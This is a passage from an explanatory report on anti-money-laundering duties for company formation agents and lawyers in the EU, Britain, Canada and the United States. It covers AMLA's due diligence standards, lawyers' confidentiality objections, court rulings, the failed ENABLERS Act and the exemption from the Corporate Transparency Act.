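The due diligence standard is the most important one for company formation. The European Banking Authority, the Union's banking regulator, wrote the first draft at the Commission's request and delivered it on 30 October 2025. AMLA took over, published its own version in February 2026 and received 325 responses. Its final text, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), is dated 30 September. The banking regulator's remit had not covered non-financial professions, and AMLA set out to make the draft usable for them.

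In its *AMLA consultation* (2026), Accountancy Europe, the accountancy profession's European federation, objected that the requirements in the February version were built around transactions. The objection has some force, because a bank can compare each payment with a client's profile, but an accountant who prepares annual accounts may first see the payments months later, and a formation agent may never see them.

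The new rules could change practice most in remote checks. The guidelines now in force on taking on clients remotely address only the financial sector. *Remote onboarding of new customers*, published by In Principle, describes the move to binding rules for all the professions as a major change. Under AMLA's *Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis* (2026), part of the February draft, a professional who never meets the client would use an electronic identity with a "substantial" or "high" level of assurance, the upper two of the three grades in European law, or a related certified service. The September text may differ in its details. Liang (2026), in *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR*, reports that the September text sets common rules for documents, electronic identities and alternative digital methods, so other methods remain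 available.

A formation agent who now accepts an emailed passport scan would need a stronger check, because the scan could be a convincing fake. An electronic identity ties the check to a credential that a government or approved provider issued to a particular human being. This makes an invented owner much harder to pass off, but the credential doesn't show who wrote the emails to the agent.

AMLA sent the standard to the Commission on 1 October 2026, along with one that defines business relationships and linked transactions and another on groups of firms. It proposed that the standards apply six months after they enter into force. Unless they enter into force by about 10 January 2027, the Regulation will start to apply before the standards that explain it.

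### The furniture designer's file

Suppose the furniture designer lives in the EU, and in the autumn of 2027 her AI agent sends a local formation agent the same request as before, including the nominee director and cryptocurrency. The client is the designer, because the company doesn't exist yet. The formation agent's file might look like this.

| Requirement | Articles | What goes in the file |
|---|---|---|
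| Identity of the client | 20(1)(a), 22(1), 22(6) | Her electronic identity or passport, with her address and tax number |
| Authority of whoever acts for her | 20(1)(i) | A note of a call in which she confirms the instructions as her own |
| Beneficial owner | 20(1)(b), 51–53 | The draft articles and share list, showing that she will hold every share, and her statement that nobody else has control |
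| Sanctions and public office | 20(1)(d) and (g) | Dated search results for her name |
| Purpose and expected business | 25 | A short description of the workshop, with an estimate of its sales |
| Source of the money | 25 | The exchange's record of the cryptocurrency sale, in her name |
| Nominee director | 22(1)(b), 66 | The nominee contract, which names her as the person giving instructions |
| Registration of the owner | 23(4), 63 | An extract from the central register, once the company exists |

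Only the second and seventh rows need much thought. The formation agent cannot identify the AI agent as a representative, and does not need to if the designer confirms that the instructions are hers. Without the call, the file would contain her passport and a series of emails, with nothing connecting them. A cautious formation agent would treat that as the doubt described in Article 19 about whether the person it is dealing with is the client.

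The request for a nominee director is odd, because she will run the workshop herself and could be its director. Nominees are legal, and she may want to keep her home address off a public register, but the formation agent should ask why she prefers someone else. She may answer that her AI agent copied the request from a standard package and that she doesn't want a nominee. The formation agent then strikes out the request, and has also learned that she may not closely read what is sent in her name.

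A notary forming the same company would collect nearly the same documents. If something looked wrong, the formation agent would report it to the financial intelligence unit, while the notary might be able to report it through their professional body instead, depending on national law.

Nothing in the table records how much of the company the AI agent will run. The designer owns the company and can overrule the software, which is enough to make her the beneficial owner. Under Article 26 the formation agent must update the file within five years, or sooner if the designer's relevant circumstances change, but no document will show it if she stops reading the emails in the second year.

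### Britain keeps the duties and changes the supervisor

The new Regulation will not apply in Britain, which has left the Union. Britain's Money Laundering Regulations 2017, which put the 2015 directive into British law, still require professionals to identify the client and any owner with more than 25%, understand the purpose of the business relationship, monitor it, and stop if the checks fail. A separate statute, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, requires them to report suspicions to the National Crime Agency. A professional who wrongly fails to report can face up to five years in prison.

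The EU and Britain are diverging on supervision. The EU will still let professional bodies supervise their members. Britain has 22 such bodies, nine for the legal professions and 13 for accountants, according to Legal Futures' *FCA to take over anti-money laundering supervision of all lawyers*, and a separate office that oversees them. In 2023 the Treasury set out four options, ranging from giving that office more powers, which many legal respondents preferred, to creating a single supervisor for several sectors. On 21 October 2025 it chose to give lawyers, accountants and formation agents one supervisor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), citing "continued weakness in supervision", according to Morrison Foerster's *FCA to Become UK’s Sole AML/CTF Supervisor for Professional Services Firms*. The FCA can apply one standard to all of them, and it doesn't depend on the professions for its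 membership. But its experience is in regulating finance, and Norton Rose Fulbright observes that it will have to learn how law firms, accountants and company services work.

In June 2026 the Treasury confirmed the plan to move anti-money-laundering (AML) supervision of professional services firms to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Lewis Silkin (2026) calls the policy settled but expects the change to take several years and to bring new tests of whether a firm's managers are fit for the role. Parliament must first pass the Financial Services Bill, and the 2017 Regulations must be amended. The Treasury's response set no starting date, according to Solicitor News' *Treasury confirms FCA takeover of AML supervision for professional services*, though Today's Wills and Probate's *Treasury publishes response to consultation on transferring AML supervision to FCA* gives 2029 as the target.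 The present supervisors will continue until the transfer. The supervised firms will pay for the change through fees, which the Treasury has yet to set.

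## Why lawyers' bodies oppose reporting duties

Britain's decision to put lawyers under a financial regulator bears on a dispute that is more than twenty years old. In 2003 the American Bar Association (ABA), the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE), the Federation of Law Societies of Canada and five other lawyers' bodies issued a joint statement on money laundering. Bar associations on several continents have since asked FATF for lighter rules, and Tilahun reports that they were insulted to be put in the same category as casinos. They generally accept that lawyers should know who their clients are, but chiefly oppose a duty to report those clients to the state in secret.

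### Candour, loyalty and confidentiality

The ABA's lobbying office argues in *ABA advocates for combating money laundering while honoring client confidentiality* (ABA Journal) that lawyers already prevent laundering and can do so because clients trust them. Suppose a restaurant owner asks a lawyer how to take a large sum of cash from an investor who wants to stay off the ownership register. If she tells the whole story, the lawyer can explain why the plan may be a crime, and she may well drop it. If she has heard that lawyers report their clients, she may leave out the cash, get advice that doesn't address her real plan, and go ahead. The lawyer would then have nothing to report and no chance to warn her.

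Reporting also conflicts with a lawyer's duty of loyalty. A lawyer must act in the client's interest, whereas a bank that reports a customer breaks a confidence but was never hired to take the customer's side. Because the ban on tipping off stops the lawyer from telling the client about the report, the lawyer may go on advising and charging the client, who cannot answer an accusation they don't know about.

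The ABA adds that an exception for privileged information would not be enough. Privilege mainly protects what lawyer and client say to each other for the purpose of legal advice, but an American lawyer's ethical duty of confidentiality covers everything the lawyer learns in representing the client, from any source. A remark by the client's business partner may be confidential without being privileged, so a lawyer could have to report it even under a law that exempted privileged information.

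This last point is weaker than it looks, because the ABA's own Model Rule 1.6 allows a lawyer to reveal confidential information to comply with other law or a court order. A reporting statute would narrow the duty of confidentiality without forcing anyone to violate it. The ABA can still argue that Congress should not pass such a statute, but it then has to rely on loyalty and candour. The candour argument is a prediction about how clients would behave, and the ABA supports it with reasoning but no data. It seems most plausible for hesitant clients like the restaurant owner, since an experienced launderer will probably lie to the lawyer whether or not the lawyer has to report.

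### The European rulings

European lawyers' main objection to reporting duties, that informing the authorities breaches the client's right to a fair trial, failed in court. In 2001 the European Community extended its money-laundering directive to lawyers, and several Belgian bars asked their constitutional court to annul the national law implementing it. That court referred the fair-trial question to the Court of Justice of the European Communities, which found no breach, according to its press release on case C-305/05, *Right to a fair trial not infringed by the imposition on lawyers* (2007). The Court of Justice reasoned that the duty applied only to financial and property transactions, which as a rule have no link to court proceedings, and that the exemption for work connected with such proceedings was enough to protect the client's right.

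The Belgian court had asked only about fair trials, so the ruling did not settle whether the duty violated the right to private correspondence. A French lawyer named Michaud raised that question. According to Strasbourg Observers (2012), he complained that the French rules were too imprecise to follow and made him disclose strictly confidential information. France's highest administrative court rejected his claims in July 2010. In *Case of Michaud v. France* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights agreed that the duty interfered with his correspondence but found no violation.

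Two safeguards persuaded the court. French lawyers had to report only when they took part in certain transactions, not when they gave legal advice or acted in court proceedings. They also sent their reports to the head of their bar, who checked that the law required a report before passing it to the financial intelligence unit. The ECBA, an association of European criminal defence lawyers, thought the outcome was probably correct but objected to how the court had dealt with the law's vagueness. The court had in effect said that lawyers should be able to work out what an unclear law means.

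The new EU Regulation may weaken the second of these safeguards, because it requires professional bodies to pass on lawyers' reports unfiltered. A bar might still be able to return a report that covers exempt information, but a lawyer who wanted to reopen *Michaud* would probably start with this requirement.

The bars had more success in a dispute over tax reporting. A 2018 EU law requires lawyers, accountants and other intermediaries to report cross-border arrangements that look like aggressive tax planning. Countries could exempt lawyers on grounds of privilege, but an exempt lawyer then had to tell the other intermediaries that the reporting fell to them. The Flemish Bar Association objected even to this duty to notify, and the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with it in *Orde van Vlaamse Balies and Others* (2022), case C-694/20.

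The judges reasoned that the right to private life protects the secrecy of legal advice, including the fact that somebody sought it. A lawyer who notified the client's accountant would reveal the consultation to the accountant, who would then have to name the lawyer to the tax authorities. The judges accepted that the intrusion was limited, since nobody learned what the advice was, and that fighting tax avoidance was a legitimate aim, but they found that the notice was not strictly necessary. The accountant already had to report unless they could prove that someone else had filed the same information. The lawyer could also remind the client of the duty to report without breaching secrecy. The European Commission argued that the authorities needed the lawyer's name to check for false claims of privilege, but the judges replied that this was not the law's purpose.

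The reasoning in the tax case does not apply so easily to reports of suspected money laundering. Somebody else had to report the same tax arrangement, but a lawyer may be the only person outside a laundering scheme who has seen anything odd, which makes it much harder to call the lawyer's report unnecessary. The judges also repeated their 2007 view that the right to a fair trial applies only where there is a link to court proceedings.

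A September 2024 ruling is more relevant to company formation. Luxembourg's tax authority had ordered a law firm to hand over everything about its dealings with a client it had advised on company law. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-432/23 / Judgment* (2024) quotes the court's conclusion that legal advice is entitled to strengthened protection "whatever the area of law to which it relates". Luxembourg's statute withheld that protection from tax advice unless the client risked prosecution, and the court found the exclusion so broad that it infringed the essence of the right. eucrim's *ECJ Strengthens Legal Professional Privilege in the Exchange of Tax Information* points out that corporate and tax lawyers now have the same protection as criminal defence lawyers in such cases. According to the OECD, which reviews how countries exchange tax information, Luxembourg has reported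 that the judgment could affect its own exchanges.

A week later the EU's lower court, the General Court, upheld a ban on providing legal advice to the Russian government and companies established in Russia. IEU Monitoring's *Restrictive measures in response to the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports the court's explanation that the right to a lawyer's advice is tied to court proceedings that are under way or in prospect. In Europe, a company's claim to receive legal advice is therefore rather weaker than its strong claim to keep that advice secret.

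### Canada's broader ruling on a narrower duty

Canadian lawyers won much more, even though the rules they challenged did not require them to file suspicion reports. The rules, which Parliament extended to lawyers in 2008, required those who received or paid out money for clients to verify the clients' identities, keep records of the transactions and run an internal compliance programme. Officials could search law offices without a warrant to check compliance, and a lawyer who disobeyed could go to prison. The Federation of Law Societies argued that the rules made lawyers collect evidence for the state against their clients.

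In *Federation of Law Societies of Canada v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2015), all seven Supreme Court of Canada judges held that the search powers in the country's anti-money-laundering law, as applied to lawyers, violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Under that law, only the lawyer could claim privilege, nobody had to tell the client about the search, and the lawyer had to name the client when claiming privilege, even though a name can itself be privileged.

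Five of the seven judges went further and recognised a new constitutional principle, that the state cannot impose duties which undermine lawyers' commitment to their clients' causes. They found the record-keeping rules also violated this principle, partly because the government wanted lawyers to gather considerably more information than the profession thought necessary. The other two judges thought the principle too uncertain to have constitutional force.

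Woolley (2015), in *Lawyers' Representation, Lawyers' Regulation and Section 7 of the Charter*, welcomed the principle but called the reasoning that followed "thin". The majority never explained how recording more about a client would make a lawyer serve that client worse. It treated the difference between Parliament's rules and the profession's as evidence of harm, which gives the profession's opinion a weight that the judges said it did not have. The majority could also have struck down the search powers and kept the record-keeping rules. This criticism is hard to answer, because noting the source of a client's money in a file that officials cannot search does not obviously make a lawyer less loyal.

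The Canadian government may still try again to make regulations for lawyers, because the Supreme Court of Canada did not strike down the provisions that authorise them. The majority also accepted that a lawyer's commitment to a client never extends to helping with a crime.

### Is forming a company legal work?

The most common reply to the bar associations is that much of what they want to protect isn't legal work. A formation agent with no legal training can set up a company, give it an address and supply a director. A client who buys the same package from a law firm is buying a commercial service, and it would be odd for that service to become secret because a lawyer provides it. Clients who wanted secrecy would then have a good reason to choose a law firm. The 2007 ruling rests on a similar distinction between transactions and court work.

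The 2024 ruling complicates this reply but does not refute it. Advice on company law is protected, so a lawyer who explains whether a client needs one company or two is doing legal work. Filing the papers and holding the purchase money look like services. But clients often want advice and services together, and a cautious client can present everything as a request for advice.

Another reply is that a launderer who uses a lawyer to hide money loses no privilege when the lawyer reports the conversation. Under the crime exception in common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, privilege doesn't cover what a client tells a lawyer in order to further a crime or fraud, even if the lawyer knows nothing of the plan.

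That is true, but the exception and the reporting duty apply at different times and on different evidence. A judge usually applies the exception after the event, with both sides present and some proof of the crime. A lawyer filing a suspicion report decides alone, on suspicion, without the client's knowledge. Some of those suspicions will be wrong, and the exception does not justify disclosing an honest client's confidences. The bars' objection is strong on this point, though it would be weaker against a system like the one in *Michaud*, where a second lawyer reviewed the report before the state saw it.

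### Who should supervise lawyers, and at what cost

The bars also object to government agencies supervising lawyers. In the United States, state supreme courts regulate lawyers, and the ABA wants to keep federal agencies out. A government that can inspect a law firm's files and punish its partners can use those powers to pressure lawyers who sue it. The danger is greatest where courts are weak, but the concern isn't far-fetched elsewhere.

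The argument that the bar must be independent has had little success as a constitutional claim. The Canadian federation asked the Supreme Court to make the independence of the bar a constitutional principle, but Slaw's *Supreme Court Declines to Enshrine the Independence of the Bar* reports that the judges adopted only the narrower principle about clients' causes. They left open whether self-regulation has any constitutional protection.

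Tilahun suspects that lawyers' bodies in North America resist more out of concern for image and self-government than for clients' rights. The Canadian federation opposed a rule that would have made lawyers report cash transactions of 10,000 Canadian dollars or more, but in 2004 it adopted a model rule forbidding its own members to handle more than 7,500 in cash. In 2008 it adopted identity checks stricter than FATF's. Its vice-president at the time said of such rules that "we should be doing it". Tilahun adds that concerns about image and self-government need not be selfish or mistaken.

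The evidence also fits the view that secret reports were the Canadian profession's real objection, since it copied nearly everything else in FATF's standards. Its resistance to federal record-keeping is harder to explain this way, though the warrantless searches might account for it.

A recent English dispute shows that supervision by lawyers' own regulators also has limits. On 21 September 2026 the High Court ruled that the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, cannot make a law firm produce privileged documents unless the client waives privilege, according to Legal Futures' *High Court* (2026). The law firm Carter-Ruck and the businessman Mohamed Amersi had challenged the regulator's powers. Kambo (2026), in *High Court ruling exposes major gap in powers to investigate misconduct*, sees a serious gap in the policing of lawyers. Rose (2026) reports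 in *MPs call for legislation to overturn Carter-Ruck privilege ruling* that Members of Parliament want legislation to stop the ruling from hindering action against money laundering. The regulator plans to seek permission to appeal directly to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *SRA Takes Carter-Ruck Privilege Fight To Top UK Court*. If the ruling stands, a law firm could withhold the most revealing part of a client's file from its own regulator, and moving supervision to the Financial Conduct Authority would not by itself change that.

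Another objection is cost. The ABA Journal article warns that compliance programmes and audits could be costly and burdensome, but gives no figure for either. A fixed cost is harder on a sole practitioner than on a firm with hundreds of lawyers, and most of those who pay it will never meet a launderer. But the bars accept that lawyers should check their clients, and those checks probably account for much of the time that compliance takes. A reporting duty adds the cost of reports, training and audits, which a country can scale down for small firms. Cost is therefore a better argument for writing the rules carefully than for having no rules.

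### Accountants and formation agents

Little of this helps accountants or formation agents. After the 2022 tax ruling, other professionals hoped for the same protection. The Court of Justice of the European Union confined it to lawyers in case C-623/22 (*Combating aggressive tax planning*, 2024), excluding even other professionals whom national law allows to represent clients in court. The court cited lawyers' special position in the justice system and found the reporting duty proportionate for intermediaries without privilege. Canada draws a similar line. Its money-laundering statute still applied to non-legal professionals after the 2015 ruling (Canadian Lawyer, 2015).

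The reporting exemption can also cover accountants when they do lawyers' work. Who counts as an "independent legal professional" is still in dispute. A Latvian court has asked the Court of Justice whether a company that provides no legal services can qualify, according to MLex's *EU court asked about 'independent legal professional' in money laundering rules* (2025).

Formation agents have hardly any claim to the confidentiality that lawyers defend, because clients don't go to them for a defence in court and an honest client loses little by telling them less. A small agency can complain about the cost of reporting with more justification than a large law firm, but it cannot plead privilege. If the bars win an exemption for lawyers while formation agents remain bound, the agents could lose business, since a client who dislikes questions can take the same order to a lawyer.

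### The ABA's alternative

The ABA offers a duty to question clients and, if necessary, stop acting for them as an alternative to a duty to report. It began with guidance in Formal Opinion 463 of 2013, which contained most of FATF's due diligence standards, and the chair of its task force hoped that such documents would make legislation from Congress unnecessary, Tilahun records. Under Formal Opinion 491 of 2020, a lawyer who knows of facts that make it highly probable that a client's request involves a crime must inquire further, and must ordinarily turn the work down if the client refuses to answer.

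In August 2023 the ABA amended Model Rule 1.16 of its ethics code to require a lawyer to inquire into the facts and circumstances of each representation and assess whether to accept or continue it. Under the official comments, the depth of the inquiry depends on risk, which the lawyer judges from the client's identity, how well the lawyer knows the client, the kind of service, the countries involved, and who pays into or receives money from the lawyer's trust account. The lawyer must keep assessing as the facts change. Under Formal Opinion 513 of 2024, a lawyer need not remove every doubt and may go ahead once a reasonable inquiry has made crime or fraud seem unlikely.

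The lawyer must refuse or withdraw if the client still seeks to use, or keeps using, the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud after the lawyer has explained that lawyers cannot help with it. FATF's threshold is lower, because a professional who cannot complete the checks must turn the client away whether or not there are signs of a crime.

A lawyer who withdraws still does not report the client, because the duty of confidentiality continues after withdrawal. Rule 1.6 permits but does not require disclosure to prevent or repair serious financial harm to someone else from a crime or fraud in which the client used the lawyer's services. This exception may not cover hiding the proceeds of an old bribe, because the harm from the bribe is already done and the lawyer had no part in it.

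Often the most a lawyer can do is make a "noisy withdrawal", which means resigning and disowning documents the lawyer prepared, so that others may guess that something is wrong. *Client insists on lying in loan application?* (Hudson, 2026) reports that a new ABA ethics opinion recommends this when a client insists on lying in a loan application. A lender who receives such a notice has reason to look again at the loan. But a client who wanted only an anonymous company may have no lender, in which case nobody would receive the notice.

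The model code binds lawyers only where a state's highest court adopts it, and discipline usually depends on a complaint. A launderer has no reason to complain about a lawyer who asked no questions. If a lawyer does ask questions and then withdraws, the launderer can approach another firm the next day, and that firm will have no warning from the first.

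## The United States, where the duty is missing and the ENABLERS Act failed

The ABA's ethics rules matter so much because no federal statute gives American lawyers a general duty to check their clients. A bank in Delaware must identify its customers and report suspicious ones, but the lawyer or formation agent who set up a customer's company has neither duty. Congress came close to closing this gap in 2022 with a bill called the ENABLERS Act. A separate law, the Corporate Transparency Act, required companies themselves to report their owners to the Treasury from 2024, but the Treasury has since exempted nearly all of them.

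### Which businesses count as financial institutions

The main American anti-money-laundering law is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes businesses keep records and file reports that investigators can use. Its due diligence and reporting duties fall on "financial institutions", which the statute defines with a list of more than twenty kinds of business. The list does not include lawyers, accountants or formation agents, although it does include banks, stockbrokers, insurers, casinos, pawnbrokers, travel agencies, jewel dealers, the Postal Service, and sellers of cars, boats and aeroplanes.

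Even a business on the list may have few duties, because much depends on the Treasury's regulations. In 2001 Congress told every financial institution to run an anti-money-laundering programme but let the Treasury grant exemptions. In 2002 the Treasury exempted several trades, calling the measure temporary. One of them was "persons involved in real estate closings and settlements", the entry most likely to cover a lawyer.

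Some businesses related to company formation have full anti-money-laundering duties. The regulations treat a state-chartered trust company as a bank, so it must identify its customers and report suspicious activity. A formation agent that only supplies an address and a director needs no such charter, and the rules don't require it to do either.

The Treasury might be able to extend the duties without Congress. The statute lets it add any business whose activity is "similar to, related to, or a substitute for" that of a business already on the list. In 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives suspicion reports, extended the duties to investment advisers, though it later postponed that rule to 2028. It has not done the same for lawyers or formation agents. A rule covering them would probably face a court challenge, because forming companies is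 much less like banking than managing investments is.

State law fills little of the gap. Someone can form a limited liability company in Delaware by filing a certificate that names the company and its registered agent, the person or business that accepts legal papers for it. The certificate does not have to name an owner. The company must give its registered agent a human contact who can receive messages, but that contact can be an employee who owns no part of the company.

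FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) described the weak regulation of gatekeeper businesses and professions as a "significant supervisory gap". Ballard Spahr's *FATF Re-Rates United States as Largely Compliant with Beneficial Ownership Recommendation* (2024) notes that in March 2024 the country was still "non-compliant", the lowest grade, on the three recommendations that cover gatekeepers' checks, reports and supervision.

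### What still binds an American gatekeeper

Professionals who aren't subject to the Bank Secrecy Act's main duties can still go to prison for money laundering. They face up to twenty years if they take part in a financial transaction with the proceeds of certain serious crimes, knowing that the money is criminal and that the transaction is meant to hide its source or owner. Knowingly moving more than $10,000 of such proceeds through a financial institution is a separate crime that carries up to ten years, even if no one tries to hide anything. The second crime doesn't cover payments that a defendant needs to make for a lawyer.

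Prosecutors do use these laws against lawyers. Mark Scott, a former partner at a large American firm, laundered about $400 million from OneCoin, a fraudulent cryptocurrency, through sham investment funds. A jury convicted him in 2019 and a judge sentenced him to ten years in 2024.

But prosecutors have to prove what the professional knew. Someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth can count as knowing it, which helps in flagrant cases. A formation agent who handles hundreds of routine orders a week and has no duty to ask questions is much harder to prosecute. Gadinis and Mangels criticise this reward for deniability.

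Nobody in the United States may deal with people on the Treasury's sanctions lists, or with companies that those people own by half or more. Sanctions law is stricter about knowledge, because the Treasury can impose a civil penalty on someone who didn't know they were breaking it. A careful formation agent therefore checks each client's name against the lists. This can stop a sanctioned person who uses their own name, but an invented name will normally match no entry, and the law doesn't separately require the agent to verify the name first.

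Any business, including a law firm, that receives more than $10,000 in cash in one transaction or several related ones must also file Form 8300 within fifteen days, naming the payer and anyone they were paying for. The business must file even if it suspects nothing. Courts have made criminal defence lawyers name clients who paid this way. The business must also tell the payer about the report by the end of the following January, whereas the ban on tipping off forbids telling a client about a report of suspicious activity.

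A formation agent who received the imagined email, in which the sender offered to pay from a sale of cryptocurrency, would be unlikely to file a Form 8300. The fee for forming a simple company is usually far below $10,000, and a bank transfer doesn't count as cash. In 2021 Congress voted to treat digital assets as cash for these reports, but in January 2024 the IRS told businesses to leave them out until the Treasury issued regulations.

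An accountant who audits a listed company and finds a likely crime must report it to the company's management and directors, and serious cases must then go to the securities regulator. This duty does not apply to new private companies, which usually have no auditor.

In states that have adopted the ABA's Model Rule 1.16, lawyers also have a duty to inquire. A formation agent who isn't a lawyer has no equivalent duty. If such an agent in the United States received the email, federal anti-money-laundering law would not require them to find out whether it came from a delegating owner, a front person or an AI agent with no human owner.

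### The ENABLERS Act

On 3 October 2021 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists began publishing the Pandora Papers, based on 11.9 million leaked files from 14 firms that sold offshore companies and trusts. The files showed that politicians and billionaires used these services, and that some of the trusts were in South Dakota. Within a week, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives, led by Tom Malinowski of New Jersey, proposed the ENABLERS Act (Establishing New Authorities for Businesses Laundering and Enabling Risks to Security).

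Supporters of the bill use the word "enabler" broadly. The FACT Coalition, an alliance that campaigns for financial transparency, uses it in its *FACT Sheets* to include lawyers, accountants and company service providers who help to move illicit money without fully understanding the risk. A duty to check clients is aimed mainly at this group, since a professional who knowingly helps a launderer is already committing a crime.

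The first version of the bill added these trades to the statute's list: investment advisers, art dealers, accountants, trust companies, payment firms, lawyers and notaries who handled financial matters for others, and public relations firms that helped clients stay anonymous. Being listed gave each trade a reason to object.

By the summer of 2022 the sponsors had rewritten the bill to apply to anyone who formed companies or other legal entities, provided trust services or processed payments for third parties. It covered lawyers and accountants when their work involved financial activity that helped to form companies or provide trusts, and it exempted payments for civil or criminal defence. This focus on services was close to FATF's approach. Lawyers who set up companies would have had much the same duties as formation agents, and trial lawyers would have had no new ones.

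The sponsors attached the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The House approved the package on 14 July 2022 by 329 votes to 101. That vote is weak evidence of how many members supported the new duties, because a member who disliked them would have had to vote against the entire defence bill.

Senators Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed a version as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill. The Senate never voted on it because leaders of the two chambers negotiated a final text in private.

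The ABA campaigned against both versions, raising its usual objections about confidentiality, the independence of the bar and cost, even though narrowing the bill to services had weakened those objections.

The final defence bill, published on 6 December 2022, did not contain the ENABLERS Act, although the Act had support in both parties. According to press reports at the time, Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, had blocked it. That committee handles changes to the Bank Secrecy Act, and negotiators rarely add a measure to the defence bill over the objection of a leading member of the responsible committee.

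Malinowski had lost his seat a month earlier. No later version has become law, and after four years the main anti-money-laundering duties still do not apply to the gatekeepers.

### What a formation agent would have had to do

The text that passed the House relied on four kinds of duty that the Bank Secrecy Act already imposes on financial institutions: identity checks, wider due diligence, an internal anti-money-laundering programme and suspicious activity reports to FinCEN. A formation agent's duties would therefore have looked much like those in FATF's standards. The text did not spell out the agent's day-to-day tasks, and the Treasury would have adapted the duties to each service by regulation.

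A formation agent who received the email would have had to establish who the sender was before taking the order. Checking the name against sanctions lists would no longer have been enough. The agent would also have needed an explanation for the request for a nominee director, and might have had to report to FinCEN if the answers made no sense.

The bill left the Treasury to decide how much checking an ordinary client would require. A small formation agent's costs would have depended on that decision, as would the chance of catching a front person with a genuine passport. It is also unclear how well the Treasury would have enforced the rules, since no federal agency has ever inspected the country's many thousands of law firms, accountants and formation agents for anti-money-laundering compliance.

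### Ownership reports to the Treasury

Congress had already passed the Corporate Transparency Act when it debated the ENABLERS Act. The earlier act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a previous defence bill. It put the duty on companies instead of their advisers, requiring most corporations and limited liability companies to tell FinCEN who their beneficial owners were. It exempted 23 kinds of entity, including banks and large operating companies, most of which the authorities could identify in other ways.

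It defined a beneficial owner as any individual who owned or controlled at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. Senior officers counted automatically. The company reported each person's name, date of birth, home address and identity document, with an image. Only the authorities and, with the company's consent, its bank could see the information. Deliberately filing a false report could lead to two years in prison.

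Companies formed from 2024 on also had to name the person who filed their formation papers and whoever was mainly responsible for directing the filing. These people would often have been employees of a formation agent or law firm. An investigator who doubted the owner's name would have known which professional to question, even though that professional had no duty to check the client.

The law excluded nominees from its definition of a beneficial owner, but only those acting for "another individual". An AI agent isn't an individual, so the exclusion didn't cover a front person who takes instructions from one. If he held all the shares, the company would apparently have been right to report him as its owner, and FinCEN's records would have shown nothing unusual.

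Reporting began on 1 January 2024, and existing companies had a year to comply. Small business groups sued, arguing that Congress had no power to demand the information. A federal judge in Alabama agreed with them in March 2024, and from December other courts repeatedly suspended and revived the deadline. In December 2025 an appeals court reversed the Alabama ruling and held the law constitutional, but the Treasury had already decided not to apply most of it.

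### The exemption becomes permanent

On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Corporate Transparency Act against American citizens or domestic companies. Later that month FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. On 11 August 2026 FinCEN announced a final rule that kept the exemption and took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Orrick's *FinCEN Permanently Lifts Certain Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) notes that American citizens and residents are also exempt as individuals. Only foreign companies that register to do business in the United States still have to report, and they can leave out American owners.

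The original rule was meant to cover about 32 million companies. FinCEN now expects the remaining duty to cover 11,667 foreign companies a year, according to FATF figures quoted in *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026). A total and an annual number aren't directly comparable, but the remaining duty clearly covers only a tiny fraction of American companies.

The Treasury's main reason was the burden on small businesses, nearly all of which are honest. It also noted that banks already collect the names of their business customers' owners. The statute allows the Treasury to exempt a class of companies only if it finds that their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to law enforcement and national security agencies. Congress had passed the law four years earlier because it believed the opposite, so critics can fairly ask what has changed since.

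Those critics include Transparency International's American branch, whose director, Gary Kalman, discussed the decision in WBUR's *Did the Treasury just make it easier to launder money?* (2026). *Limited Corporate Transparency Opens the Door for Fraud & Other Crimes*, published in October 2026 by GAO, Congress's auditor, warns that drug cartels and fraudsters may hide who owns a company to launder money or to obtain federal funds they could not otherwise get.

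The cost argument is stronger in total than for any one company. FinCEN estimated in 2022 that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report. For 32 million companies, that comes to roughly $2.7 billion, not counting updates or the extra cost for companies with complex ownership. Whether this is too much depends on how useful the reports would have been, and the system was in full operation too briefly to show that.

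The exemption's dividing line is harder to defend, because it depends on where a company was formed, regardless of who owns it. A foreign owner who registers an overseas company in Delaware has to report, but one who forms a new company there does not. If foreign ownership is the main risk, the rule exempts the companies that foreign owners can most easily create.

Relying on banks also leaves a gap. A bank asks about owners when a company opens an account, so it learns nothing about a company that holds only property or cryptocurrency, or that banks abroad. In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify a business customer's owners again each time the customer opens another account, unless they have reason to doubt the information they already have. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November proposal that would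 also change how often banks collect this information.

The lost register, however, was weaker than its supporters sometimes imply. FATF found that FinCEN's system has no checks on the information companies submit, so a false name could have stayed there until an investigator noticed it. The register would have helped most when owners told the truth, or when their lies gave prosecutors a charge that was easier to prove than laundering.

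For a company formed in an American state, the three versions of the law compare as follows.

| Question | ENABLERS Act, if it had passed | Corporate Transparency Act in 2024 | Federal law since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the formation agent verify the client? | Yes, under Treasury rules | No | No |
| Must the company report its owner to FinCEN? | Not under this law | Yes, unless exempt | No |
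| Must the formation agent report suspicions? | Yes, under Treasury rules | No | No |
| Does FinCEN learn who filed the papers? | Not under this law | Yes, unless exempt | No |

The ENABLERS Act and the Corporate Transparency Act would have worked best together. FinCEN could have compared the owner a company reported with the owner a formation agent had found, much as European professionals will have to compare their findings with a central register. Domestic companies no longer have to file ownership reports, so one can no longer argue, as one could in late 2022, that those reports will soon make the ENABLERS Act less necessary.

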